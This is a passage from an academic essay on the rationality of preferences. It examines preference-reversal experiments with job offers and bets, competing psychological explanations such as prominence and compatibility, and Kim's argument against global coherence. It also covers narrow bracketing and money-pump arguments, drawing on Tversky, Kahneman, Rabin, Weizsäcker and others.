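Suppose a student chooses B and then writes $40,000 for C. By her own account, A is as good as C. But C is better than B, because it has the same vacation and pays $3,500 more. In symbols,

A ~ C and C ≻ B, so A ≻ B.

This contradicts her choice, a result psychologists call a preference reversal. Job B pays $5,000 more than job A but offers ten fewer vacation days, so her choice implies that those days are worth less than $5,000 to her. Her answer of $40,000 implies that they are worth $8,500.

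The inference assumes that she prefers more money when the vacation is the same. The economists Cubitt, Munro and Starmer, whom Kim cites, tested this assumption and found that violations of it could not explain preference reversals.

The inference also assumes transitivity. A student might have stable preferences that run in a circle, with B ≻ A, A ~ C and C ≻ B, and report them accurately in both tasks. If so, she should be indifferent between A and C when asked to choose. But in 1988 Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic found that when people choose between two options they have judged equally attractive, they tend to choose the one that is better on the more important attribute. If the students do the same, they will choose C over A for its salary. Their ranking of A and C would then change with the task, which a stable cycle cannot explain.

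Careless mistakes are not a good explanation either. Let q be the share of students who really prefer B, and suppose that everyone has the same chance e of giving the wrong answer, where e is below 1/2. The share of answers that favor B is then

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e,

which is above 1/2 only if q is above 1/2. This holds even if people make more mistakes in one task than in the other. So if most students really preferred B, most answers should favor B in both tasks. To explain the result by mistakes, we would have to say that one of the tasks pushes people toward a particular answer.

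### Bets in the laboratory and the casino

Psychologists first found such reversals with bets. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between pairs of bets and later bid for each bet separately. In each pair, the P bet had a higher probability of winning, and the $ bet offered more money. For example, the P bet might be a 90 percent chance of $10 and the $ bet a 30 percent chance of $30, both worth $9 on average. Participants who chose the P bet often bid more for the $ bet.

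Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to how people arrive at a bid. A bidder starts with the amount he could win and adjusts it downward. If he doesn't adjust far enough, he might bid $12 for the $ bet and $8.50 for the P bet. When he chooses between the bets, he doesn't need to name an amount, so the $30 has less influence on him.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to remove the effect in 1979. Participants might have had no reason to take the questions seriously, so Grether and Plott paid some of them according to their decisions, but the reversals remained. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino where patrons also reversed their preferences, both between bets that would lose them money on average and between bets that would make them money on average. According to Kim, reversals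 clearly disappear only in a market where other people make money from them.

Neither job offer involves any risk, so these reversals can't depend on how people think about probabilities. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found a more general pattern, the prominence effect. The prominent attribute, which is the one that people find most important or that stands out most, has more influence when they choose between options than when they match them by filling in a missing value to make them equal. If salary is the prominent attribute of a job, this explains why students chose the better-paid job but asked for so much money when they matched.

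### Telling options apart and making them equal

To explain the prominence effect, Fischer and colleagues propose the task-goal hypothesis, which says that people give the prominent attribute more weight when the goal of a task is to differentiate among options than when it is to equate them. This is plausible for the jobs. A student who has to pick one needs a reason to prefer it, and a higher salary is a good reason. If the student instead has to make the two jobs equally attractive, they must balance the lost vacation against the extra pay, so the vacation is harder to neglect.

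A small change in weights is enough to produce a reversal. Let the $5,000 difference in salary count as one unit and the ten-day difference in vacation as another. Suppose a student gives salary a weight of 0.6 and vacation a weight of 0.4 when she chooses. She chooses B, because its advantage is worth 0.6 and A's is worth 0.4. If she swaps the weights when she matches, the ten days are worth

0.6/0.4 × $5,000 = $7,500,

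and she writes $39,000 for job C. Had she kept her original weights, the ten days would have been worth about $3,300, and she would have written about $34,800, in line with her choice.

Fischer and colleagues used the hypothesis to extend the prominence effect to other tasks, including two that consultants often use to measure clients' preferences. One is choice-based matching, which uses choices to find the point of indifference. The other is difference comparison, in which people compare differences between levels of the attributes. They report that three studies strongly supported the hypothesis and cast doubt on competing explanations. This is a problem for consultants, because the weights they measure for a client may depend on the method they use.

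### Compatibility with the answer

One rival explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their answer. This fits the bets well. A bid is an amount of money, so the bidder gives extra weight to the amount he could win.

Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, found strong evidence for scale compatibility in a study where they knew the correct answers. In their first experiment, eighty business students imagined working for a company that sells ski vacations. Bars of different lengths on a screen showed how much the company valued a lower price, better slopes, a greater chance of good snow and two other attributes. The students had to apply these values, not their own, and earned more money for accurate answers. In one practice question, they estimated the price at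 which a trip with a 90 percent chance of good snow would be as good as a $300 trip with a 50 percent chance. The correct answer was $570.

In this study and a second one with more complicated values, the students matched options fairly accurately, except that they gave far too much weight to the attribute they had to fill in. Huber and colleagues describe an earlier study in which price seemed ten times as important when people stated their trade-offs in prices as when they used any of three other methods.

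But scale compatibility makes the wrong prediction about the jobs. It implies that the students should have given salary too much weight, because they answered with a salary. Each extra dollar would then have made up for more lost vacation, and they would have asked for too little money for job C. Starting from job A's salary of $31,500 and adjusting too little would also have produced a low answer. The students asked for so much that their answer contradicted their choice, so something else must have outweighed both effects.

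We could test this by leaving out the vacation days instead. We would ask students how many days would make a job that pays $36,500 as good as job A. If they answered eight, they would again imply that A is better than B, since B offers only five. Scale compatibility and the goal of equating the jobs would both increase the weight of vacation here. If both explanations are partly right, reversals should be more common in this version than in the original.

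Another kind of compatibility concerns the strategy people use. People can choose between options by comparing them on the most important attribute and ignoring the rest. To match options, they have to produce a number, which calls for a more quantitative comparison. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports evidence for this view from several tasks with options that differed in two attributes, such as price and quality. People most often favored the option that was better on the more important attribute when they chose between the options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They did so less often when they rated the options, and least often when they matched them or stated what each was worth in money.

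These results also fit the task-goal hypothesis, because choosing and judging the strength of a preference both involve telling options apart. Choice-based matching could separate the two explanations, because people give qualitative answers while trying to make the options equal. Two groups would answer the same series of choices between job A and versions of job C with different salaries. We would tell one group that the aim is to find the salary that makes the jobs equal, and let the other treat each question as a separate choice. If the goal matters, the first group should give salary less weight than the second, whereas the groups should not differ if only the type of answer matters.

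### Ratings that behave like choices

Another possible explanation, restructuring, is that someone who has to choose exaggerates one option's advantages and plays down its faults to make it seem clearly better. A student who leans toward job B might tell herself that five days is plenty. She does not need to do this when she judges each offer separately, so we would not expect a prominence effect in her judgments.

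In *The Judgment-Choice Discrepancy* (1994), Montgomery, Selart and colleagues tested this with 72 psychology students in Sweden. In one of eight problems, a school had to hire a teacher. One candidate scored 91 for subject knowledge and 74 for teaching skill, and another scored 75 and 90. Most participants regarded teaching skill as more important. The scores came from a pilot study in which twelve other students filled in missing values to make such pairs equally attractive. Each problem also included two less important candidates, so that participants who had to rate the options would be less tempted to choose first.

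Half the students chose one option in each problem, and the other half rated every option from 0 to 100. On average, the choosers took the option that was better on the prominent attribute 65 percent of the time and the option that the pilot group had judged equally attractive only 17 percent of the time. The raters rated those same options highest 64 percent and 21 percent of the time. So ratings showed the prominence effect about as strongly as choices did.

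Some of the students thought aloud, and their comments suggested that they did restructure the options more often when choosing than when rating. But this can't explain why the effect was just as large in the ratings. The result is also hard to reconcile with the simple version of strategy compatibility, since a rating from 0 to 100 is a quantitative answer. Montgomery and colleagues proposed a modified version.

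The task-goal hypothesis can explain the result if people who rate four teachers side by side are trying to tell them apart. But then it is less clear why ratings fell between choosing and matching in the earlier experiments. We need to decide what the goal of a rating task is before seeing the ratings, or the hypothesis will fit whatever we find. With only 36 students in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference between rating and choosing.

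Evangelidis (2015), in *Preference Construction under Prominence*, found that people rely less on the prominent attribute when they doubt the figures. People deciding how much to donate after a natural disaster considered the number of survivors in need more important than the number of deaths, but their donations depended on the number of deaths because they thought that figure was more reliable.

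Evangelidis also found that adding other options can reduce the effect. Suppose a third job pays $31,000 with 14 vacation days. Job A is better than this job in both respects, which gives students an easy reason to choose A without deciding how much salary matters. In his experiments, people could become less likely to choose the option with the best score on the prominent attribute when he added an option that was clearly better or worse than one of the others, or a compromise between them. If students relied less on salary when choosing, their choices should be closer to their matches, with fewer reversals. This is a prediction, because the experiments measured only choices.

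### Saving money or seeing the world

Kim suggests instead that someone could have had the goal of saving money for the future when she chose between the jobs, and the goal of continuing her world travels when she did the matching task. Each answer would then fit the goal she had at the time, and she would have been first-order rational in both tasks.

Nobody measured whether the students had these goals. The goals in the task-goal hypothesis are to differentiate and to equate, and a student can have either whether she is saving for a house or planning a trip to Peru. Kim claims only that someone could have had the goals he describes, and admits that people's actual goals may be hard to identify. He mentions a published interview in which a participant recognized that her preferences were inconsistent but refused to change them, apparently because she thought the two tasks had different aims.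 But the aims of choosing and pricing would explain her refusal just as well as a change in what she wanted from life would.

His explanation also needs to account for the direction of the reversals. If students just happened to think of saving at one moment and travel at another, about as many should have switched from A to B as from B to A. Perhaps putting a price on ten days of vacation makes people imagine what they would do with them. We could test this reasonable guess by asking students after each task what they had wanted from the job.

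A stricter test would hold the goal fixed. If the reversals come from switching between the goals of saving and travel, they should disappear when everyone has the same goal and knows what trade-offs it requires. The business students who judged ski trips were in roughly this position, since they all had to follow the company's values. They still made different errors in different tasks, so the form of a question can affect people's answers even when their goal stays the same.

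It is less clear that this explains the prominence effect. Huber and colleagues expected the students to overweight the most important attribute when choosing, but the main error they report for choices is overweighting the worst levels of the attributes. Their design tests only how well people express trade-offs they already know. The prominence effect may arise earlier, while people are still working out their trade-offs, and a goal like Kim's could influence them at that stage.

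Even if the task-goal hypothesis is correct, the goals it describes don't give people reasons for their preferences, as Kim wants goals to do. A student's aim of saving money gives her a reason to care more about salary, whereas the aim of telling two jobs apart may cause her to care more about it without giving her a reason to. If she realized that she had ranked $5,000 above ten days of vacation only because she had to pick a job, she would probably see that as a reason to reconsider.

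The experiment supports Kim's claim that trade-offs can change from one problem to the next, but not his claim about what changes them. The student sees both salary and vacation in both tasks, so to keep her trade-offs fixed, Dietrich and List would have to find some other property that became salient in only one task. On Kim's theory, whether she made a mistake depends on her goals, which we don't know. If her goal implied that ten days were worth less than $5,000, her choice was right and her match was wrong. If she had no goal that determined how the two compare, we have no grounds on his theory to criticize either answer.

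### Constructed preferences and distorted answers

Many psychologists conclude from such results that people construct their preferences as they need them instead of recalling ones they already have. Kim argues that if people have no settled preferences before they deliberate, a theory of rationality should say how to construct them, as well as requiring that the resulting preferences be coherent.

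The experiments show that people's answers depend on the task, but people may still have had preferences beforehand. In the ski study, the company's values were definite and the students could see them on the screen, yet their answers still varied with the task. A defender of stable preferences can argue that the student comparing job offers likewise knows, at least roughly, what vacation is worth to her, and that one or both of the tasks distort her answer.

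This defender still has to say what her real preference is. Huber and colleagues could compare each answer with the bars on the screen, but we have no such chart of the student's own values. We might trust the answer she keeps after we point out the conflict and give her time to think. If she settled on the same trade-off whichever task came first, and still accepted it a month later, we would have some evidence that she already had that preference. But she might have formed it only when we pointed out the conflict, so we would want the same result from people who had never noticed a conflict.

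Another possibility is that her preferences are stable but imprecise. She may be sure that ten days are worth more than $3,300 and less than $7,500 but have no view about where in that range their value lies. Choosing leads her to one end of the range and matching to the other. If so, the task can shift her valuation only within that range, and she should prefer job A in both tasks if B pays only $34,000, and job B in both tasks if it pays $40,000. This fits fairly well with Kim's view that people have stable values that leave many trade-offs open, but it also lets a defender of stable preferences keep much of the traditional picture, giving up only the requirement of completeness, which many philosophers already reject.

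According to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, preferences in formal economic theory are stable judgments that compare options in every respect that matters. Kim explains that Hausman can therefore deny that what people reveal in a particular task is a preference in this sense. On this view, the reversal does not refute the claim that rational people have stable preferences. But if ordinary people seldom form such complete judgments, the theory describes few of their choices.

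Some changes in preference may be reasonable responses to information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that many apparent biases come from a sensible use of subtle cues, and that people's preferences change along with their beliefs. A student who sees job B might infer that $5,000 is the usual compensation for giving up ten days of vacation, and decide that the offer is fair. Someone who had done only the matching task would lack this clue. But the students in this experiment had already seen job B when they did the matching task, so they had the clue for both tasks unless they forgot it.

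If a student constructed her preference when she chose job B, she apparently didn't keep it until the matching task a short while later. Simon (2008) studied how long constructed preferences last and noted that the little evidence, from a somewhat different area, suggested they don't last far beyond the original decision. Simon also questioned whether it would be good for them to last, since a trade-off made for one decision would then limit a person's freedom in many later ones.

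## Two pairs of bets and whether preferences must agree across problems

Someone who drops each trade-off once she has used it keeps her freedom in later decisions, but deciding things separately can cost her money. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked people to imagine facing two decisions at the same time:

- **First decision:** gain $240 for certain, or take a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
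- **Second decision:** lose $750 for certain, or take a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

As Ellis and Freeman report in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), only 16 percent gambled in the first decision, but 87 percent gambled in the second. Altogether, 73 percent chose the sure gain and the gamble on the loss. We can see what is wrong with this pair by adding up the results:

| | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
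|---|---|---|
| **Sure gain, gamble on the loss** | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| **Gamble on the gain, sure loss** | gain $250 | lose $750 |

Both rows have the same chances, but the unpopular pair pays $10 more in each column. Ellis and Freeman report that when Tversky and Kahneman offered people the two rows directly, everyone chose the second.

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) say that someone brackets narrowly when she evaluates her decisions separately, and broadly when she evaluates their combined results. They add that 60 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants still chose the worse pair when playing for small amounts of real money.

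Someone can choose the worse pair even if her preferences are coherent within each decision. Suppose she has the prospect-theory values from the marathon example, where a gain of x is worth √x and a loss of x is worth −2√x. She prefers the sure gain, worth about 15.5, to the gamble on the gain, worth about 7.9. She also prefers the gamble on the loss, worth about −47.4, to the sure loss, worth about −54.8. She uses the same values in both decisions, but makes the mistake of never applying them to the combined totals.

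### Three requirements

How serious this mistake is depends on how much coherence rationality requires. Kim mentions two readings of his own theory, a weak one and a strong one, and contrasts the theory with a more ambitious requirement:

- **Weak requirement:** the agent must have rational preferences for the decision problem she now faces.
- **Strong requirement:** she must have rational preferences for each of the many problems she could face, taken one at a time.
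- **Global coherence:** her preferences in different problems must also fit with one another, so that a single coherent ranking could serve for all of them.

In the weak and strong requirements, "rational" means coherent and in line with the agent's goal for that problem. Kim does not reduce rationality to either requirement, because he thinks people can be rational in some respects and not in others.

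The strong requirement does not imply global coherence. Suppose Steve can eat at a restaurant with excellent seafood or at one with excellent steak, and the two are otherwise alike. He prefers the seafood when planning his vacation and the steak when choosing a lunch. Each ranking is coherent, since it has only two options. Each can also fit a goal, since he may want to try something new on vacation and have a filling meal at lunch. But no single ranking can include both preferences.

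Steve could reply, as Maurice did about staying at home, that seafood on vacation and seafood at lunch are different outcomes. On Kim's theory, this reply works only if the occasion matters to Steve's goal. If he only wants the best taste from either meal, and the occasion doesn't change how anything tastes to him, his two preferences conflict.

Global coherence also does not guarantee that someone meets the strong requirement. Steve might rank steak above seafood in every problem he faces. But if his goal today is to follow his doctor's advice and avoid red meat, his preference for steak is irrational today, even though it matches his preferences on other days.

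The requirements no longer differ if the same goal and values apply in every problem. Kim treats a goal as a function from values to desires, so the same goal and values always give the same desires. If those desires rank every outcome, then Steve's preferences in each problem are parts of one ranking. But this only works if the goal leaves no choice undetermined. The marathon runner's goal of finishing unless it causes lasting damage was compatible with continuing at any risk below 5/6 and also with stopping at any risk above 1/4. She could follow the first rule in one race and the second in the next, and both decisions would fit her goal.

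Hardly anyone has one goal for everything, but a stable meta-preference, like the smoker's ranking of her possible preferences, could also link an agent's preferences across different problems. Suppose Steve always prefers the goal of eating cheaply to the goal of eating quickly, and uses the second only to break ties. At lunch he goes to the cheapest restaurant. At a resort where every meal is included in the price, he goes to the restaurant with the fastest service. In both cases he ranks meals by price and then by speed, so his preferences are globally coherent even though he seems to have changed his goal.

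A meta-preference can also vary with the occasion. If Steve prefers the goal of pleasure on vacation and the goal of health on workdays, his rankings of seafood and steak may still differ between the two, but his meta-preference now connects them. If he eats for pleasure on a workday for no particular reason, he goes against that meta-preference, and we can criticize him for it without saying that he must eat the same way on vacation.

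### Why Kim rejects global coherence

Kim argues that global coherence does not apply to human beings. Any outcome or state of the world could come up in some decision. His example of an outcome is owning a donkey that wears a blue hat, which could be a lottery prize. A ranking that serves for every possible decision must therefore rank complete descriptions of what might happen. A complete description answers every question, including whether corn grows on the eastern shore of Lake Winnebago and where each particle in the universe is. Thirty yes-or-no questions already allow more than a billion combinations of answers. No human being can grasp a complete description, so nobody can have the preferences between such descriptions that global coherence would govern.

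He compares this to asking someone to rank alarms by how much they would startle a dog, when the alarms are too high-pitched for humans to hear. It would be silly to insist that the ranking be transitive, because the person cannot make the judgments.

Kim argues that people cannot deal with a complete description one question at a time, because the answers may depend on each other. For example, someone may believe that large objects of some kind are usually red, so her separate beliefs about size and color do not determine what she believes about the two together. Similarly, ranking jobs by salary and by location separately is not enough for her to rank jobs that differ in both. She has to consider both properties in a single thought, and for a complete description that thought would have to include every property.

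A more realistic requirement would leave out whatever is irrelevant. Kim calls this adequate coherence. Someone choosing between chicken and fish can forget about donkeys but not about whether the restaurant is clean, because cleanliness could change which meal she reasonably prefers. Local coherence, which Kim accepts, asks for less still:

| Requirement | What Steve must consider when he chooses a restaurant |
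|---|---|
| **Global coherence** | Every possible state and outcome |
| **Adequate coherence** | Everything that could reasonably change his preference, such as price, speed, health and cleanliness |
| **Local coherence** | Only what he has marked as relevant, such as price if his goal is a cheap meal |

Kim thinks adequate coherence is nearly as hopeless as global coherence. In a game of chess, a great many possible continuations are relevant to the next move. Even a plan for the weekend affects the planner's family, her work and the people she meets, and those effects have further effects. Kim quotes Bengt Hansson, who wrote that a usable theory must let a businessman decide how much to bid for a job without a complete strategy for his firm. Local coherence allows this because it lets him decide what to neglect.

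Kim also considers a vaguer requirement, that people be as coherent as their abilities and situation allow. He initially sets it aside because it would replace a fixed standard of rationality with a variable one, and because we must first settle what a person should consider within a single problem. But he eventually adopts a view of this kind, which replaces the single requirement of global coherence with several more limited ones and treats rationality as something like competence, where we naturally ask how competent someone is and at what.

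### Flip-floppers

One of these limited requirements concerns how people choose goals for a group of problems. Steve is first-order rational if his preferences suit his goal for today's lunch, and second-order rational if he chose that goal well. In a third-order problem, he considers many lunches together and asks what he should aim for when he picks a goal for each. His options are strategies for evaluating lunches.

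Kim applies this to the students who reversed their ranking of the two job offers. He says that such a student has no coherent strategy for evaluating job offers, even if she had a good goal for each task, saving money in one and traveling in the other. He calls people like her flip-floppers.

She arguably has a strategy, since "think about savings when choosing and about travel when matching" tells her what to do in each task. But it is a bad strategy because both tasks concern the same jobs, and she cannot act on both answers if she has to accept one of the jobs. Steve's policy of eating for pleasure on vacation and for health at work has the same form, but he can follow both parts.

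Kim is unsure how strongly to criticize flip-floppers. He suspects that the answer depends on how the problems are related. He cites G. K. Chesterton, who thought that people who want to be many different people miss the joys of commitment but admitted that their position is rational. So Kim allows some requirements of coherence across problems but doesn't say which problems they cover.

### Small worlds and dispositions

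Leonard Savage, whose axioms Kim assumes, knew that people cannot consider everything. He wrote that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by the principles of rational choice, even if we limit the states and acts as narrowly as is reasonable. He tried to deal with this by using small worlds, simplified descriptions of a situation that ignore most distinctions between states and between outcomes. The woman crossing the city used a small world with two states, clear roads and jammed roads, though each covers many ways the day could go.

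Kim presents his theory as an attempt to say what a small world must be, with the agent's goal determining its boundary. But a small world can be too small. A natural test is whether the agent would keep her preference if she added more detail. The preferences in the two pairs of bets fail this test. Someone who considers only the first decision has a small world with three outcomes: a gain of $240, a gain of $1,000 and no gain. If she includes the second decision, she has four combinations to compare, and she no longer wants the pair she chose.

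People can easily compare four combinations, so Kim's argument that nobody can grasp a complete description gives her no excuse. The argument is also compatible with a requirement to enlarge a small world when doing so is easy and would change the decision.

One can also defend global coherence itself. Kim assumes that a person must consider every outcome to have coherent preferences across all problems. We could instead require only that she be disposed, whichever problem she faced, to form preferences that fit with those she would form in other problems. Most people have never added 4,817 and 2,306, but they are disposed to give an answer that agrees with the rest of their arithmetic. Similarly, Steve need not have thought about the donkey to be disposed to rank it sensibly if someone offered it as a prize.

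On this reading, preference reversals show that people fail to meet the requirement, just as they make mistakes in long sums, rather than that it doesn't apply. Kim could answer that people have no dispositions at all toward descriptions too complex for anyone to understand. This is true, but a defender can limit the requirement to problems that a person could understand, which include Steve's meals and the students' jobs.

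The requirement can also allow an incomplete ranking. Jeffrey's weaker condition, that a person could fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules, can apply across problems too. It would forbid Steve to hold preferences that no single ranking could contain, but would constrain his preferences about donkeys only once he had some.

Even this modest version can have surprising consequences. Ellis and Freeman recall a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a bet but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Suppose he maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet however rich or poor he was. Then he would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened in the first ninety-nine, so he should prefer ninety-nine bets to a hundred. By the same reasoning, he should prefer ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none, so he should refuse the hundred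 bets as well. His two answers therefore conflict unless he would accept the single bet at some levels of wealth, and we can see this without grasping a complete description of the world.

### The price of deciding separately

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that bets like Tversky and Kahneman's can lead nearly every narrow bracketer to choose a worse pair of options than another available pair, not just those who avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Their theorem uses the risk premium of a gamble, which is the gamble's average payoff minus the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. Suppose that adding a fixed sum to every payoff of a gamble changes a narrow bracketer's risk premium by more than some amount d. Then there are two independent decisions, each with two options, in which she will choose a pair that is worse than another available pair by d.

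An example with ordinary preferences shows how the proof works. Someone finds an even chance of $0 or $200 exactly as good as $80, so her risk premium is $20. If we add $1,000 to both payoffs, she finds an even chance of $1,000 or $1,200 exactly as good as $1,095, so her risk premium falls to $5.

1. We offer her $81 or the smaller gamble, and she takes the $81.
2. We offer her $1,094 or the larger gamble, and she takes the gamble.
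3. In total she gets $1,081 or $1,281, with equal chances.
4. If she had done the opposite each time, she would have got $1,094 or $1,294, also with equal chances.

She loses $13 whatever happens. We could raise her loss to almost $15, the difference between the two risk premiums, by moving the sure amounts closer to her points of indifference. She paid to avoid a risk in one choice but accepted the same risk in the other, where avoiding it would have cost less.

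The only people who are safe are those whose risk premium never changes when we add a fixed sum. Among people who maximize expected utility, they are the ones who are risk neutral or have a utility function such as −e^(−rx), where r measures how cautious they are. If X and Y are the payoffs of two independent gambles, then

E[e^(−r(X + Y))] = E[e^(−rX)] × E[e^(−rY)],

where E stands for the average. A cautious person of this kind wants the product to be as small as possible, and she achieves that by making each factor as small as possible. So she loses nothing by deciding separately. But this protection requires the gambles to be independent. If they can be correlated, Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that a series of choices can lead any narrow bracketer who is not risk neutral to a worse combination than she could have had. This is a version of Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem, named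 after a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

Rabin and Weizsäcker also consider people who give most of the weight to their total payoff and only some to each payoff separately. However small the weight on separate payoffs is, there are two decisions in which such a person chooses a worse pair, unless her utility function belongs to the safe family.

To see how common the mistake is, they repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment at University College London, with the amounts scaled down so that $240 became £2.40. Of the 53 people who played for real money, 28 percent chose the worse pair. Of 48 others who considered imaginary amounts a hundred times larger, 54 percent did. Another 45 people playing for real money saw the four combinations already added up, and none chose the worse one. In a survey of the American public with imaginary amounts, adding up the results reduced the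 share who chose the worse pair from 66 percent to 6 percent.

Adding up did not always work so well. In another pair from the survey, people chose between gaining nothing and an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600. They also chose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Someone who refuses the first gamble and accepts the second has an even chance of losing $1,000 or breaking even. Someone who makes the opposite choices has an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100, which is better. Yet when people saw the two combinations side by side, 29 percent still chose the worse one, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. Narrow bracketing cannot be the reason, because these people had only one decision to make.

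From the survey answers, they estimate that people made about 89 percent of their decisions narrowly. This figure assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk apart from random error, but it hardly changed when they let broad and narrow bracketers differ. People with more education or better mathematical skills did not do significantly better.

These results do not necessarily refute the weak requirement, even though each choice in the popular pair is coherent. The weak requirement concerns the problem a person now faces, and the participants faced both decisions on the same sheet, with instructions to look at both before answering. If the pair is a single problem, even the weak requirement rules out the popular answer for anyone whose goal is to make money. If there are two problems, each answer can be rational by itself. A participant could have wanted a sure gain in the first and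 a chance to escape any loss in the second, and satisfied both goals. Any objection would then have to be to her goals, neither of which concerns the total she takes home.

### Selling vacation days and buying them back

The students who considered job offers never faced the consequences of both their answers. Suppose one of them, like the student whose weights for salary and vacation swapped, values ten vacation days at about $3,300 when she chooses and at $7,500 when she matches. She has a job that pays $31,500 and gives her 15 days of vacation.

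Her employer offers her a choice between this contract and one with $4,000 more pay and ten fewer vacation days. She chooses the new contract and now has $35,500 and 5 days. A month later, the employer asks what pay cut would exactly balance ten more days. She says $7,500, and the employer settles for $7,000. She is back to 15 days of vacation, but her salary is $28,500, which is $3,000 less than she started with. If nothing changes, the employer can repeat both trades.

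Critics of such exploitation arguments can reply that she would see what was happening and refuse the second offer. She prefers more salary to less when the vacation is the same, so comparing the result with her original contract gives her a reason to refuse. But that comparison connects the two decisions, as the defender of coherence wanted. The objection shows that she need not settle on one price for vacation in advance, as long as she keeps track of the combined effect of her trades.

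Another objection is that real employers rarely set such traps. Rabin and Weizsäcker concede that they have not studied how often these situations arise naturally. But a narrow bracketer can lose money without an opponent. Nobody traded against the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, who were just given two offers. Someone who makes many different decisions over a lifetime is likely to come across a pair like this by chance, and one pair is enough to make her combined choices worse than they could have been.

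The most important objection is that losing money in this way need not be a sign of irrationality. Suppose the employee has a child between the two offers and now cares much more about time at home. She sold her vacation cheaply and bought it back at a high price, losing the same $3,000, but she changed her mind for a good reason and should not be called incoherent. The loss is a sign of irrationality only if the form of the question changed between the trades and nothing that matters to her did. Global coherence, as Kim defines it, concerns the preferences a person has at one time for different problems, so it also permits such a change of mind.

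Real trading seems to make people more coherent. In 1990, Y. P. Chu and R. L. Chu published an experiment on preference reversals in simplified, market-like settings. As Kim describes it, participants went through a money pump, and their reversals disappeared. Kim's explanation is that people who don't want to lose money have to face the third-order problem and find a coherent strategy for evaluating bets.

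They may have learned something more limited, such as not to name a high price for a bet when someone might hold them to it. To find out, we could ask them the next day about jobs with different salaries and vacation days, with no trading. Their reversals should be rarer there too if they had adopted a general strategy of checking their answers against each other, but as common as anyone else's if they had only learned to protect themselves in the market. In either case, the market experiment shows that people can be coherent across problems when it pays, which makes it harder to argue that they are incapable of it.

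None of this gives Steve a reason to eat the same food on vacation and at lunch. He cannot trade one meal for the other, and how much he enjoys the seafood does not depend on last month's steak. The draft paper *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* makes this idea precise for choices whose results add up. Bracketing makes no difference to what a person chooses if and only if her preferences are additive, which means that some utility function U represents them and satisfies

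U(X + Y) = U(X) + U(Y)

for all bundles X and Y. If the value of one result depends on the other, she can do better by considering them together.

### How people bracket, and whether they want to be coherent

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment can show that someone is not a broad bracketer, but not that she is a narrow one. A narrow bracketer could make any of the four pairs of choices, depending on her attitude to risk. Ellis and Freeman therefore designed experiments that could rule out either. Each participant made five decisions with one or two parts, and in each part she divided a budget between two goods. Payment depended only on the totals. In the two-part decisions, relative prices differed between the parts, so a broad bracketer would buy more of each good where it was relatively cheap.

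The researchers then tested each person's choices for narrow and broad bracketing. For narrow bracketing, they treated every part as a separate choice and checked whether the preferences revealed by these choices ever formed a cycle. For broad bracketing, they did the same with the totals. This let them examine how people bracket without assuming much about what people want.

In one experiment, participants divided money between two strangers. Those whom Ellis and Freeman classified as broad bracketers gave $14 to one stranger and $2 to the other in one part of a decision. In the other part, they gave nothing to the first stranger and $12 to the second, so each ended up with $14. The narrow bracketers divided the money in the first part almost equally, giving $7.75 and $8.25 on average. An observer who saw only that part would wrongly conclude that the broad bracketers did not care about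 equality.

In their 2024 study, Ellis and Freeman reported that 40 to 43 percent of participants in each of three experiments were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 percent with broad bracketing. Many people fitted neither model perfectly. After allowing for errors and for how precise each model's predictions are, they found that narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of people, broad bracketing 13 percent, and a mixture of the two 6 percent. In a shopping task where the experimenters fixed the value of every bundle, narrow bracketers earned an average of $1.34 less than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

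Inattention only partly explains narrow bracketing. In a follow-up experiment, prompting people to examine both parts made more of them do so but did little to increase broad bracketing. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to combine the parts but did not. They may not have known how, or may not have thought it worth the effort. If the effort outweighed what they stood to gain, deciding separately was sensible, though this justification is weaker for Tversky and Kahneman's problem, which has only four combinations to compare.

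*When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, examines whether people regard incoherent choices as mistakes, which is a separate question from how often they make them. In a laboratory experiment, participants first reported which of several axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with a financial incentive to answer truthfully. They then chose between lotteries, and could reconsider if their choices violated an axiom they had endorsed. Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to fit them.

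This is better evidence than the choices alone that people accept some requirements of coherence, because participants could have kept their choices and given up the axiom. But it only covers lotteries in a single session. Someone may want her choices between lotteries to be transitive without wanting her choice of vacation to constrain her choice of lunch. We could test whether people want this broader consistency by asking them to endorse or reject a rule that one set of trade-offs should govern all their decisions about food, or about jobs, and then showing them where they had broken it. If Kim is right that the case against flip-flopping depends on how the problems are related, people should be more willing to revise their answers about two versions of the same job than about two meals a month apart.
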